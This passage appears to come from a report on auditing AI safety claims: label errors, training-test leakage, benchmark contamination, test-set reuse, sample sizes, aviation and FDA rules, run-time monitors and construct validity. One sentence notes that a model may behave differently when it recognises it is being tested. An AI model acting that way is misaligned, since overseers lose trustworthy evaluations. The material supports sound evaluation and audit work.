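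Labels are harder to get right when the questions are more difficult. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, which covers expert knowledge in many fields. They approved 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 unresolved. Eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the revised exam. Not every revision fixed a wrong answer, but *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) found that 16 of 99 physics questions from the same exam had incorrect or physically impossible answers.

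To assess the labels for a particular product, the auditor needs to re-check a fresh random sample of them. *Evaluating Encoder and Decoder Models for Extended Clinical Concept Recognition* re-checked 200 randomly chosen cases from a test set of Japanese clinical texts, and 8 of them (4%) needed a correction. With a sample of that size, the true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 8%.

Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, tested a way to estimate the share of wrong labels with fewer expert checks. They used 33,403 wildlife records from Kenya, of a kind that can determine conservation payments. An existing method typically needed 4,021 checks to estimate the share to within two percentage points. Theirs needed 603, because it sent the experts mostly to large groups of records whose labels were hard to predict. They also show that the overall share of wrong labels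 isn't enough, because some errors affect the measure of biodiversity more than others. Labelling cattle as lions adds a rare species, whereas confusing two common antelopes changes little. Correcting the Kenyan labels cut the measure from 8.16 to 4.94.

In the chest-scan test, the most harmful label errors are collapses that both the radiologists and the program missed. Suppose the program left 850 of the 900 scans labeled negative unflagged, and eight of those 850 show a collapse. A random sample of 100 would miss all eight more than a third of the time. Because there are only 850 scans, the auditor should have someone re-read them all.

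## Whether the test data were kept apart from development

A test with perfect labels can still mislead if the model has already learned some of the answers. Leakage occurs when information about the test data reaches the model or its developers before the test. When test items appear in a language model's training data, researchers call this contamination. Leakage usually raises the score, and an auditor can't detect it from the score alone.

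### Patients in both sets

Suppose the auditor of the chest-scan program compares the lists of patient numbers and finds that 60 of the 300 positive scans come from patients who also have scans in the training data. The program found the collapse in all 60. It found 225 of the other 240, or 93.8%, compared with the 95% the company claims. If the overlap made no difference, all 15 misses would fall among those 240 scans only about 3% of the time, so the program probably benefited from the overlap. A model can memorise the shape of a patient's ribs along with the label "collapse". This helps because someone whose lung has collapsed once is more likely to have it happen again.

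Which figure to use depends on the claim. A hospital that supplied no training scans will have few or no patients in common with the training data, so it should use the 93.8%. At one of the four hospitals in the test, some future patients will already have scans in the training data, so the 95% might hold there. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, make the same exception for claims about people or cases that overlap with the training data in the same way.

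The 60 collapses might also have been easier to detect for another reason, such as being larger. The company could check this by retraining the program without those patients and testing the new version on their 60 scans. The auditor should also remove the same patients' negative scans, or the overlap will still make the false alarm rate look too low.

Removing the patients who are in both sets doesn't remove all the overlap. If so many patients are in both, some of the training scans probably came from the same hospitals as the remaining 240 scans, and so share those hospitals' machines and practices. Kapoor and Narayanan cite pneumonia models trained on one hospital's images that did worse on another's because of subtle differences in how each hospital produced them.

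### The main forms of leakage

Developers can cause leakage without noticing, often by taking reasonable steps in the wrong order. The table lists the main forms.

| Form | Example | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|---|
| The same record in both sets | One scan, saved at two sizes | Search for near-duplicates |
| The same patient or scene in both sets | Two scans of one patient, or two frames of one drive | Match on patient, site and time |
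| Processing fitted on all the data | Staff copied rare cases before splitting the data | Read the scripts in the order they ran, then rerun them after the split |
| A feature that gives away the answer | A drain that a doctor inserted to treat the collapse | Ask when each input becomes available, and score cases without the feature |
| Training data from after the test period | A model that predicts 2024 from data that include 2025 | Compare the dates in the two sets |
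| Contamination | Test questions on a public website | Test for memorised items, and write new ones |

File hashes find only identical copies, so they miss a scan saved at another size. To find near-duplicates, a program can reduce each image to a grid of 64 squares and record whether each square is lighter or darker than average. Two versions of one scan will differ in only a few squares. Comparing 1,200 test scans with 100,000 training scans takes 120 million comparisons, which an ordinary computer can do quickly. Chest scans all look rather alike, so a person has to review the closest pairs.

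Matching on patient numbers fails when a patient has visited two hospitals, or when a hospital assigns new numbers for each export. The hospitals can instead use a shared secret key to compute a code from each patient's name and date of birth. The auditor can then match the codes without learning who the patients are.

Road data need to be split by drive or, better, by place. Suppose a camera records ten frames a second and the developer randomly assigns 80% of the frames to training. 96% of the test frames will have at least one neighbour in the training data, recorded a tenth of a second earlier or later. The test would measure little more than the model's recall of streets in its training data.

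Processing causes leakage when it carries information between the training and test data. Developers who have few positive cases sometimes copy them to train the model on more. If they make three extra copies of each positive scan and then split the data at random, again with 80% for training, about 99% of the positive scans in the test data will have an identical copy in the training data. Splitting the data before copying avoids this problem. Developers also cause leakage if they choose which measurements the model should use by checking how well each one predicts the answers in the whole dataset.

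Features that give away the answer are harder to find because someone has to understand the task. Kapoor and Narayanan describe a model that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs for it. The FDA's draft guidance gives the example of skin photographs in which doctors had laid a ruler beside the melanomas. It also warns that if the same shortcut appears in both the development and test data, the test may not expose it. Photographs from a new hospital where doctors don't use rulers would expose the shortcut.

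Kapoor and Narayanan propose a model info sheet with 21 questions, in which developers have to argue that each type of leakage is absent. An auditor needs the code and data to check the answers.

### How common leakage has been in research

Kapoor and Narayanan found 22 reviews from 17 fields that reported errors in machine-learning research. All of them found leakage, and the errors affected 294 papers. The list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024.

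These totals don't give a rate, because the researchers didn't search systematically and 156 of the 648 papers come from a single review of studies that predict court decisions. The total is probably too low, because most reviewers read only the papers, not the code. The individual reviews are more informative, though they vary. One review of radiology papers found problems in 16 of 62, and another in 39 of 50.

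Kapoor and Narayanan also re-examined research on predicting civil wars, where complex models seemed to perform much better than older statistical ones. All four papers that made this comparison had leakage, and nobody could have found it by reading them. In one, the researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not perform substantially better than logistic regression, a decades-old method.

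Most of these papers describe research models that nobody sold, so this record is a reason for caution in product audits but doesn't show how common the problem is in products.

### Contaminated tests for language models

Separating the sets is much harder for language models because developers train them on huge amounts of text from the web. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways test questions get into the training data. Developers may collect the test's files, or blog posts and teaching materials that discuss its questions. They may also fine-tune the model on similar questions, or deliberately include the test to raise the model's score. Filters that remove exact matches miss paraphrases and translations. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) adds that related material can be enough to lead a model to the answer, even if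 it hasn't seen the question.

An auditor with access to the training data can search it. Without access, the auditor can test the model for memorised items:

- Give the model the first half of a question and see whether it produces the rest word for word.
- Hide one of the wrong options in a multiple-choice question and ask the model to supply it. Many cities are not the capital of Australia, so a model that repeatedly supplies the exact wrong city has probably seen the test.
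- Rewrite the questions without changing their difficulty, and see whether the score drops.
- Write new questions after the developer has finished training the model.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) reports that some commercial models could fill in wrong answer options that had been hidden from them. It also cites a review of 55 studies that found no detection method consistently reliable across all types of contamination, levels of access and stages of training. If a model reproduces a question exactly, that is strong evidence of contamination, but failing to reproduce it proves little, because the model may still have learned the answer.

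There is clear evidence that leading models have seen test tasks in training. SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix real bugs from public software projects. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that every leading model the company tested could reproduce the original human fix, or exact details of the problem description, for some tasks. It also reports evidence that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen in training. OpenAI stopped using the test and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* then estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken, so avoiding contamination had not been enough to make the test sound.

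*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) examined 20 benchmarks. Some base models (models before fine-tuning) reproduced complete questions and reference answers that weren't in their input. When the researchers gave no credit for these items, some models' scores fell substantially and the ranking changed. A developer who fine-tunes a public base model on carefully separated data may still fail a leakage check, because the base model has already learned the test.

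Giving a model no credit for questions it has memorised is harsh, since it might also be able to solve them. Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, including 150 that it can recite. Without credit for those 150, its score falls from 70% to 55%. If the auditor instead removes them from the test, the score is 550 of 850, or about 65%. The 55% is a safe minimum. The 65% is fairer to a single model, but models that had memorised different questions would then be scored on different tests.

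The best evidence for a safety claim comes from new, private questions. But when an auditor sends them to a model on the developer's servers, the developer could store them and train the next model on them. The auditor needs a contract that forbids this, sealed hardware of the kind Schnabl and colleagues used, or new questions for each audit. None of these measures prevents a model from behaving differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

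### How repeated testing wears out a test set

A test set can stop giving fair results even if no one trains on it. Suppose the chest-scan company develops many versions of its program, and each would find 90% of collapses in the long run. It tests them all on the same 300 positive scans. By luck, some versions will find more than 270 and others fewer. The company sells the version with the best result. The table shows what the company could expect if the versions make their mistakes independently.

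| Versions tested | Average result of the best version | Chance that the best finds at least 285 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 270 of 300 (90.0%) | 0.1% |
| 10 | 278 of 300 (92.6%) | 1.3% |
| 100 | 282 of 300 (94.1%) | 12% |
| 1,000 | 285 of 300 (95.1%) | 72% |

With 1,000 versions, the company could therefore expect to report 95% for a program that finds 90%. In practice, versions of one program tend to miss the same scans, so the inflation would be smaller. A larger test set also reduces the inflation. With 3,000 positive scans, the best of 1,000 versions would score about 91.7%.

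Test scores can become more misleading if developers use each result to decide what to try next. In an extreme case, someone fills in 100 answer sheets for a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, and learns only the total score of each sheet. They reverse every answer on the sheets that scored below 50%, then answer each question by a majority vote of the 100 sheets. The resulting sheet will score about 60% on the test, because each total contains a little information about the correct answers and the vote combines it. With 1,000 sheets, the score would be about 79%. On new questions, the same method would score 50%. A team that keeps whatever changes raise its test score is doing something similar, usually without meaning to.

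Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard whose users compare the answers of two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that the site let a few favoured companies test several models privately and publish only the best result, and that Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most. In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points, enough to win about 64% of comparisons. The researchers also submitted several variants to the real leaderboard and found that a company could gain an advantage even if its models were identical.

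An auditor should ask how many versions the company tested, as well as how the chosen one scored. The access log for the test data should list each version tested, with its hash. But the log can't show what happened to a copy of the data, so a developer who downloaded the scans once could have tested many versions on a laptop without leaving a record. If the auditor suspects this, the best check is to run the program on new scans of the same kind. A drop in score larger than chance would explain suggests that the developers tuned the program to the old scans.

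### Ways to protect a test set

The simplest protection is to sequester the test data, which means keeping them out of the developers' reach. A separate team or an outside organisation holds the scans, runs each version and reports only the overall result. Organisers of machine-learning competitions have long worked this way. The coin-tossing example shows that sequestration isn't enough if developers can request unlimited scores, so the holder also has to limit how often they can do so.

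Two methods from 2015 allow more tests by revealing less information in each. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt designed one of them, the Ladder, for competition leaderboards. The holder of the test data publishes a new score only if it beats the previous best by more than a fixed step, and otherwise repeats the old one. If the step were five percentage points and the starting score 50%, nearly all the coin-tossed sheets would get the same reply, and the majority vote would have almost no information to combine. But developers can't see real improvements smaller than the step.

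Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed the reusable holdout, in which a program compares each version's score on the training data with its score on the sequestered data. If the two are close, the program reports the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the sequestered data. If they are far apart, it reports the sequestered score with a little random noise added and deducts one unit from a fixed budget. Once the budget is used up, the holder retires the test set. Large neural networks often score nearly 100% on their training data, so the two scores would often be far apart and the budget would run out quickly. Using validation data in place of the training data would probably work better.

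Both methods suit a long series of development tests. For the final test of a safety-critical product, a single run on new data is easier to explain and audit.

### What EASA and the FDA ask for

Under EASA's concept paper, the test set for safety-related uses should share no data point with the training and validation sets. Independence should be stricter for more critical systems, but the paper leaves the details to the developer's own data quality requirements. The rule about data points is weak if read literally, because two frames from one landing, a tenth of a second apart, are different data points, and so are two scans of one patient. An auditor should check whether the developer's requirements also separate the data by flight and by airport.

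EASA warns that a further development cycle may invalidate the test set, but doesn't specify when. If the chest-scan company studied the 15 missed collapses and retrained the program to find them, the 300 scans would become tuning data, and a better result on them would be little evidence that the program had improved on new scans. Changing only the colour of the alarm would not invalidate the test set.

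The FDA defines test data more specifically, as data that characterise the AI's performance and that the algorithm never sees during training, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* (2024), which quotes the December 2024 text. Test data should be independent of the training and tuning data, and the agency prefers that they come from different sites than both. The agency issued a new version of this guidance in August 2025 (FDA, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, 2025). Its principles of good machine learning practice list patients, data acquisition and sites as possible sources of dependence between training and test data, as quoted in a forum post, *References for independence of training and testing data sets for device validation*.

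In its draft guidance, the FDA warns that "validation" in US device regulation means confirming that the finished product meets the requirements of its intended use, not choosing between versions. In a file that describes good results on "validation data", the term could have either meaning, so an auditor has to ask which applies. The agency counts what developers call "internal testing" as part of development. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finalising the draft is among the agency's top priorities for the 12 months from October 2026.

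The most detailed rules on reuse are in FDA guidance from 2022 for programs that mark suspicious areas on medical images. It doesn't formally cover programs that sort a queue, like the one in the chest-scan example, but the problem is the same. The agency discourages reuse because a program may become tuned to the test data. It accepts that medical data are hard to collect, however, and recommends these controls for manufacturers who do reuse them:

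- draw the test cases at random from a larger collection that keeps growing;
- retire cases from outdated equipment or procedures;
- set a small, fixed limit on how often any case may be used;
- keep everyone outside the assessment team away from the data, and give them only summary results;
- log who used the data, under what conditions and with what result.

The log should include results that the manufacturer never reported to the agency, which would reveal if a company had tested 1,000 versions and submitted one. It should also show that the developers had finalized the program before the test.

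The FDA also asks manufacturers to report results separately for reused and new cases. Suppose the chest-scan company had 3,000 positive scans and drew 300 at random for each release. On average, the tests of two successive releases would share 30 positive scans. If release 2.2 found all 30 of those but only 243 of the 270 new ones (90%), its overall detection rate of 91% would be slightly too high. Thirty scans are too few to prove that the developers had tuned the program to them, but the auditor would have good reason to ask for the access log.

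## How much testing a safety claim needs

A test on new, correctly labelled scans can still be too small to support the claim based on it. A program that finds 19 of 20 collapsed lungs scores 95%, the same as one that finds 285 of 300. But a program with a true sensitivity of only 80% would find at least 19 of 20 about 7% of the time. Auditors allow for such luck with a confidence bound, which is a limit on the true error rate, computed from a sample by a method that is right in a stated share of cases, usually 95%.

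### The zero-failure rule

The arithmetic is simplest when a system passes every trial. Suppose it fails in a share p of cases, and one trial tells you nothing about the next. It passes a single trial with probability 1 − p, and n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor wants enough trials that a system this bad would have at most a 5% chance of a clean run:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

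The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the natural logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. The developer therefore needs about 3/p trials without a failure. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 100 takes about 300 trials (299 exactly), and showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 (29,956 exactly).

Each failure raises the number of trials required. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 100, a developer needs 473 trials if one fails, 628 if two fail and 773 if three fail. The developer has to set the permitted number of failures before the test. Otherwise it could extend the test after each failure until the system passed, and the 95% confidence level would no longer hold.

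A good system can also fail such a test. A program that fails once in 1,000 cases is ten times better than the required 1 in 100, yet it has only a 74% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. Sensible developers therefore plan for more trials than the minimum.

### The 300 scans and the 12

Most real tests include some failures, so auditors use an exact interval, which has a lower and an upper limit. The chest-scan program found 285 of 300 collapses. The lower limit is the sensitivity at which it would find 285 or more only 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the sensitivity at which it would find 285 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. The table gives the intervals for all the positive scans and for three subgroups, assuming the program found all four collapses in children.

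| Scans | Found | Measured sensitivity | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 285 of 300 | 95.0% | 91.9% to 97.2% |
| Fixed scanners | 277 of 288 | 96.2% | 93.3% to 98.1% |
| Portable scanners | 8 of 12 | 66.7% | 34.9% to 90.1% |
| Children | 4 of 4 | 100% | 39.8% to 100% |

The company can claim to have shown a sensitivity of at least 92%, but not at least 95%, because a program that finds only 92% of cases could plausibly have produced the same result.

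The program very probably does worse on portable scanners. If it did equally well on both kinds of scanner, four or more of its 15 misses would fall among the 12 portable scans only about 0.2% of the time. But 12 scans are too few to show how much worse it does. To estimate that to within about five percentage points, the company would need roughly 340 portable scans with collapses.

The perfect score for children is even weaker evidence. A program that missed half of all children's collapses would still find four out of four in one test out of 16, on average. To show a sensitivity of at least 90% in any subgroup, a developer needs a test in which the program detects all of 29 collapses from that subgroup. Auditors therefore can't judge a claim that "performance was consistent across age groups" without the number of collapses in each group.

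Auditors can also mistake chance variation between subgroups for a real difference. If they check 20 groups in which the program performs equally well, and the results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look unusual at the 5% level. The portable scanners are a stronger case because the company had already listed them as a known gap, and because the 0.2% result is still significant after correcting for 20 comparisons.

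### Showing that a new version is no worse

Developers often want to claim that an update changed nothing, for example after compressing a model to run on cheaper hardware. To support this, the developer has to choose a margin, such as two percentage points, and show that the true difference is smaller. Failing to find a difference doesn't support the claim, since a small test would miss most differences.

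The number of cases this takes depends on how often the two versions disagree. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gives this formula for testing both versions on the same cases:

n = (2.49 × √d / m)²

Here d is the share of cases that one version gets right and the other gets wrong, and m is the margin. The 2.49 corresponds to a 5% chance of wrongly declaring the versions equivalent and an 80% chance of correctly declaring them equivalent if they are equally accurate. If releases 2.1 and 2.2 of the chest-scan program disagreed on 4% of collapses, the company would need about 620 positive scans to show that their sensitivities differ by less than two percentage points, but it has only 300.

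Models with similar scores can still differ on which questions they get right. Singh compared two compressed versions of one language model on 1,000 maths questions. Their scores were 0.58 points apart, but exactly one version was right on 17.7% of the questions. At that rate, a two-point margin requires 2,730 questions, and a one-point margin requires four times as many.

Singh also audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to the original. The claims may well be true, but readers can't check them. None had a numerical margin set in advance, and none came with per-item results (the output and score on each test case) for the tasks it relied on, which outsiders would need to work out d.

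### Why very low failure rates are out of reach

The zero-failure rule becomes a serious obstacle when a failure could kill many people. The usual targets for large aircraft are fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, one hazardous failure per 10 million, and one major failure per 100,000. The table shows how much failure-free testing each target would take.

| Target (failures per hour) | Hours without a failure | Time with 100 copies running day and night |
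|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 4 months |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 34 years |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 3,400 years |

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also considered running several independently written programs and taking a majority vote of their outputs. If each program fails once in 10,000 hours and the failures are independent, two will rarely fail together. But showing that the failures are independent to that degree would require measuring how often the programs fail together, which takes as long as testing the combined system.

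Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). If a system has run for t hours without failing, and you had no prior opinion about its failure rate, the chance that it runs another s hours without failing is t / (t + s). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, and the chance of another million is about 0.1%. They also examined the other evidence that developers offer, such as good engineering practice and the record of earlier systems, and found it too weak to make up for the shortfall in testing.

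*Driving to Safety* (2016), a report by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applies the zero-failure rule to self-driving cars. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance, and the result would show only that the cars were no worse than human drivers. Showing that they were 20% better, with a reasonable chance of success, would take about 11 billion miles.

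### What the argument assumes

These figures depend on assumptions that rarely hold exactly. Two of them make the real requirement larger.

The trials have to be independent. Suppose the 300 positive chest scans came from 150 patients, two scans each. If the program misses a collapse in one scan, it will probably miss it in the other. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two results, the 300 scans carry as much information as 200 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 91% to 98%. Similarly, 100 cars that cross one city on one foggy night don't provide 100 independent tests of the software in fog. An auditor should count patients, flights or journeys as well as scans, frames or miles.

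The system and its surroundings also have to stay the same throughout the test. No company would leave its driving software unchanged for 12.5 years, and each update could introduce a new fault. Strictly, the count of test miles restarts at zero with every release. Most engineers wouldn't accept this for a small change, but to keep counting the earlier miles, the company has to argue that the change was small, and it can't establish that from those miles.

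Critics most often attack the third assumption, that nobody knows anything about the system before the test. It is false for a car whose developers have analysed its hazards and run an earlier version for years, but it is hard to decide how much weight to give that knowledge.

### Giving credit for prior evidence

Bayesian methods combine a prior opinion with test results. They normally require a prior probability for every possible failure rate, which nobody can justify. Strigini and other researchers therefore developed conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor commits to a single statement and assumes the worst about everything else.

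The statement might be: "Before any road testing, we are 90% sure that the death rate is no more than a tenth of the human rate." Call that confidence θ, the lower rate ε and the human rate p. In the worst case consistent with the statement, the death rate is either exactly ε or just above p. After n miles without a death, the confidence that the car is no worse than a human driver is at least

θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn))

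To reach 95% confidence, the company needs no miles if it started out 95% sure, about 76 million if it started out 90% sure, and 159 million if it started out 80% sure. If it started out only 50% sure, it needs 300 million, which is more than the 275 million it hoped to avoid.

So the method substantially reduces testing only for a company that can already justify considerable confidence. An auditor who accepts a 90% prior has to examine the evidence for it at least as carefully as the mileage. The method usefully makes the prior explicit, so that someone can challenge it.

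### Testing something more common

Another option is to count milder, more frequent events. Kalra and Paddock put the human rates at 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. The zero-failure rule then requires about 3.9 million miles without an injury, or 1.6 million without a crash. Companies with large fleets do compare injury rates.

To draw conclusions about deaths, however, an auditor has to assume that the ratio of mild to fatal crashes is roughly the same for automated cars as for human drivers. This assumption may be wrong, because a car that never speeds or tailgates could avoid most small collisions and still fail to recognise a person lying on the road. Impact speeds and the kinds of people hit are better evidence of whether the assumption holds than the total number of crashes.

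Simulation can produce rare situations on demand. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a van once in 100,000 miles, and the car must hit fewer than one in 1,000 of these pedestrians. Testing that limit, which equals one collision in 100 million miles, would take 300 million miles of driving but only about 3,000 encounters in a simulator. The company still has to know how often the situation occurs, repeat the test for every other dangerous situation, and allow for situations nobody has listed. It also has to show that the simulated pedestrian looks to the software like a real one. An auditor can test this by recreating recorded near misses in the simulator and checking whether the car reacts as it did on the road.

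### Building the system so that the AI matters less

Engineers can also add a safeguard, such as a simple monitor that hands control to a conventional backup when the AI component does something dangerous. This is called run-time assurance. If the component fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours, and the monitor misses one in 10,000 of those failures, the combination fails once in 100 million hours. Testing each part takes only about 30,000 trials.

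The multiplication is valid only if the monitor is no more likely to fail when the component does. If 1% of the component's failures happen in conditions that also blind the monitor, such as thick fog, the combination fails at least once in a million hours, a hundred times the rate obtained by multiplying. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 programs, written by different people from one specification, on a million inputs. The programs failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

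A monitor that works differently from the AI component, for example by using radar instead of a camera, should share fewer of its weaknesses. This is probably the most promising reply, because engineers can often keep the monitor simple enough to verify by conventional methods. But *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US report that assessed run-time assurance, concludes that safety-critical use of AI in aviation still requires significant advances in assurance and certification.

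### Guarantees from learning theory

A generalisation bound is a mathematical guarantee, derived from the training itself, that limits the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error on unseen data of the same kind. EASA asks developers to give numerical values for these bounds. Each bound has the form "with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is less than ε", where the probability is over the random draw of training examples.

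The classic bounds go back to Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis in 1971. EASA quotes this version:

gap < √[(d × ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N]

N is the number of training examples, and d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the family of models is by the largest number of examples it could fit whatever their labels. For example, straight lines in a plane can split three suitably placed points into two groups in every possible way, but can't do this for any set of four points, so their VC dimension is 3.

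For a simple model with VC dimension d = 10, trained on a million examples, the formula gives a gap below 1.1 percentage points with 95% confidence. A model that errs on 2% of its training data would then err on at most about 3.1% of new data. The VC dimension of a neural network is usually at least comparable to its number of weights. With d = 10 million and 10 million examples, the bound is 83 percentage points, which is useless. Reducing the bound to one point would take about 1.2 trillion examples.

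The bound is this loose because it has to hold for the worst model in the family, on any kind of data. In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that large networks can memorise images with randomly assigned labels. A network that does this learns nothing useful about new images. The formula doesn't distinguish between memorising and finding a real pattern, so its guarantee has to allow for memorising.

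EASA finds that the bounds for large models are often too large unless the developer has an unreasonable amount of training data. It allows for tighter bounds, which developers can sometimes get by compressing the model. But Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues warn in *MLEAP*, the research project that EASA commissioned, that some complexity measures based on the size of the weights correlate negatively with generalisation. A developer who relied on one of these could choose the worse model.

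In the meantime, EASA points developers to bounds from the test data, which don't depend on the model's complexity. With about 15,000 independent test cases, a standard formula gives 95% confidence that the true error rate is at most one percentage point above the measured one. The test cases must have played no part in development. Like all the bounds here, this one applies only to data of the same kind, so it gives no assurance about an airport with unfamiliar runway markings.

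### EASA's limit on criticality

Aviation has long used conventional software in functions where a failure would be catastrophic, although nobody tested it for three billion hours. Developers trace every line of code to a requirement and show that their tests exercise all of it. These methods don't carry over to neural networks, because a network's weights don't correspond to individual requirements. Bezzecchi and colleagues also point out that a single test case can achieve 100% coverage, since every input exercises every neuron to some degree.

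That leaves a gap at the top of the scale, which EASA handles by keeping machine learning out of the most critical items. Aviation grades each item of software or hardware from level A, the most critical, down to level E. Under Issue 2 of the concept paper, EASA will initially accept models trained on labelled data only if the AI component contains no items at level A or B. For models trained without labels it accepts only level D, partly because generalisation bounds are even harder to establish for them. Similar limits apply in air traffic control. EASA cites limited operating experience and the lack of accepted methods for its most demanding objectives.

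Aviation developers can normally justify a lower level for an item if an independent item backs it up. EASA currently doesn't allow this for items inside an AI component, so a developer couldn't get around the limit by running two level C models side by side to meet a level B requirement.

It is less certain whether the draft Issue 3 of June 2026 keeps the exclusion in the same form. EASA's announcement of the draft doesn't mention the exclusion, and neither does the paper EASA prepared for a conference of aviation authorities in September. But in a statement quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA describes its separate proposal for binding rules, NPA 2025-07, as "initially limiting the criticality level of AI systems". That suggests a limit will remain, but not necessarily at the same levels.

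The draft may relax the ban on reductions. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unofficial summary of the draft's opening chapters, a developer who shows that an AI system makes operations safer overall could have the system's required level lowered by one. An EASA board would decide, and the reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failures. If the final version includes this, auditors will need to check the claimed safety benefit with the same arithmetic, because the developer would have to show an improvement on accident rates that are already very low.

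## Whether the evaluation measures the danger and can be repeated

A developer learns little about safety from a test that measures something other than the danger, even with enough trials and well-labelled data kept separate from training. A test has construct validity if it measures what it is claimed to measure. For the chest-scan program, that is the ability to find the collapsed lungs that harm patients. An auditor has to check that the 95% reflects this ability and that another team would get a similar figure.

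### From a score to a safety claim

To get from "the program found 285 of 300 collapses" to "the program is acceptably safe for sorting the queue", the company needs four premises:

1. The score is right. The program really did flag 285 of the 300 scans.
2. The test samples the intended property. The scans and the way of counting reflect the ability to find dangerous collapses.
3. That property predicts behaviour in use. The program will find dangerous collapses just as reliably in the buyer's emergency department on a busy night.
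4. That behaviour limits the harm. If the program finds that share of dangerous collapses, few patients will die waiting.

### Wrong scores from correct records

A score can be wrong even if every record is genuine, because it also depends on the script that marks the system's outputs. Singh scored one language model's answers to a set of maths questions, then changed the filter, the part of the script that picks the final answer out of the text. The model's measured accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6%, although its answers were the same. This was one model on one set of questions, so the effect may usually be smaller.

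The same error can occur in safety tests. If a script counts every reply that contains "I can't" as a refusal, a reply that begins "I can't recommend this, but here is how" would count as safe. An auditor can check for such errors by reading a random sample of outputs alongside their scores.

Testers can also score the wrong model. When a request to Claude Fable 5 triggered a flag in Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, the tool recorded the switch in a separate log entry and not in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model they had scored.

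### Average accuracy and dangerous errors

A small collapsed lung often heals without treatment, but in a tension collapse, trapped air presses on the heart and can kill within an hour. The table shows invented results by severity for the company's program and a rival, both tested on the same 300 scans.

| Type of collapse | Scans | Release 2.1 finds | Rival finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 184 | 182 | 160 |
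| Large | 100 | 97 | 95 |
| Tension | 16 | 6 | 15 |
| All | 300 | 285 (95%) | 270 (90%) |

Release 2.1 scores better but is much more dangerous. If 30% of patients with a missed tension collapse died, and 0.5% of patients with a missed large collapse, about three patients would die with release 2.1, compared with 0.3 with the rival. A program could produce results like these if its training data mostly showed thin strips of air beside the lung, which look quite different from a completely collapsed lung.

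An auditor should therefore ask for results by severity, which requires someone to label the severity of each collapse. The company would also need more tension collapses, because 6 out of 16 is compatible with a true rate between 15% and 65%, and adding small collapses wouldn't narrow that range.

Counting the frames in which a detector misses a pedestrian can hide the danger in driving. Suppose a car's camera takes ten frames a second. One detector misses each pedestrian in 10% of frames, at random, so it will almost never miss anyone for a whole second. Another detects most pedestrians in every frame but never detects one in a hundred, perhaps someone in a wheelchair, so it misses only 1% of frames. The second detector has the lower error rate, but it would let the car hit someone. A better test would count the pedestrians that the detector fails to find in time for the car to stop.

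Researchers often check construct validity by comparing tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that scores on different tests of the same property should rise and fall together (convergent validity). The pattern of scores should also distinguish that property from others (discriminant validity). For example, an auditor could collect scans of patients whose lung has recovered but who still have a chest drain. If the program flags most of them, it has partly learned to detect drains.

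### The review of 445 benchmarks

Deciding what a test should measure is harder when the property is "reasoning" or "harmlessness". In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed how researchers deal with this in benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare language models. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published up to 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model cut those to 522. Then 29 experts checked the 522 papers and kept 445.

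Nearly every paper had a weakness in at least one area:

- 78% defined the property that the benchmark was meant to measure, but almost half of these definitions were contested.
- Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a working database query.
- 53% gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.
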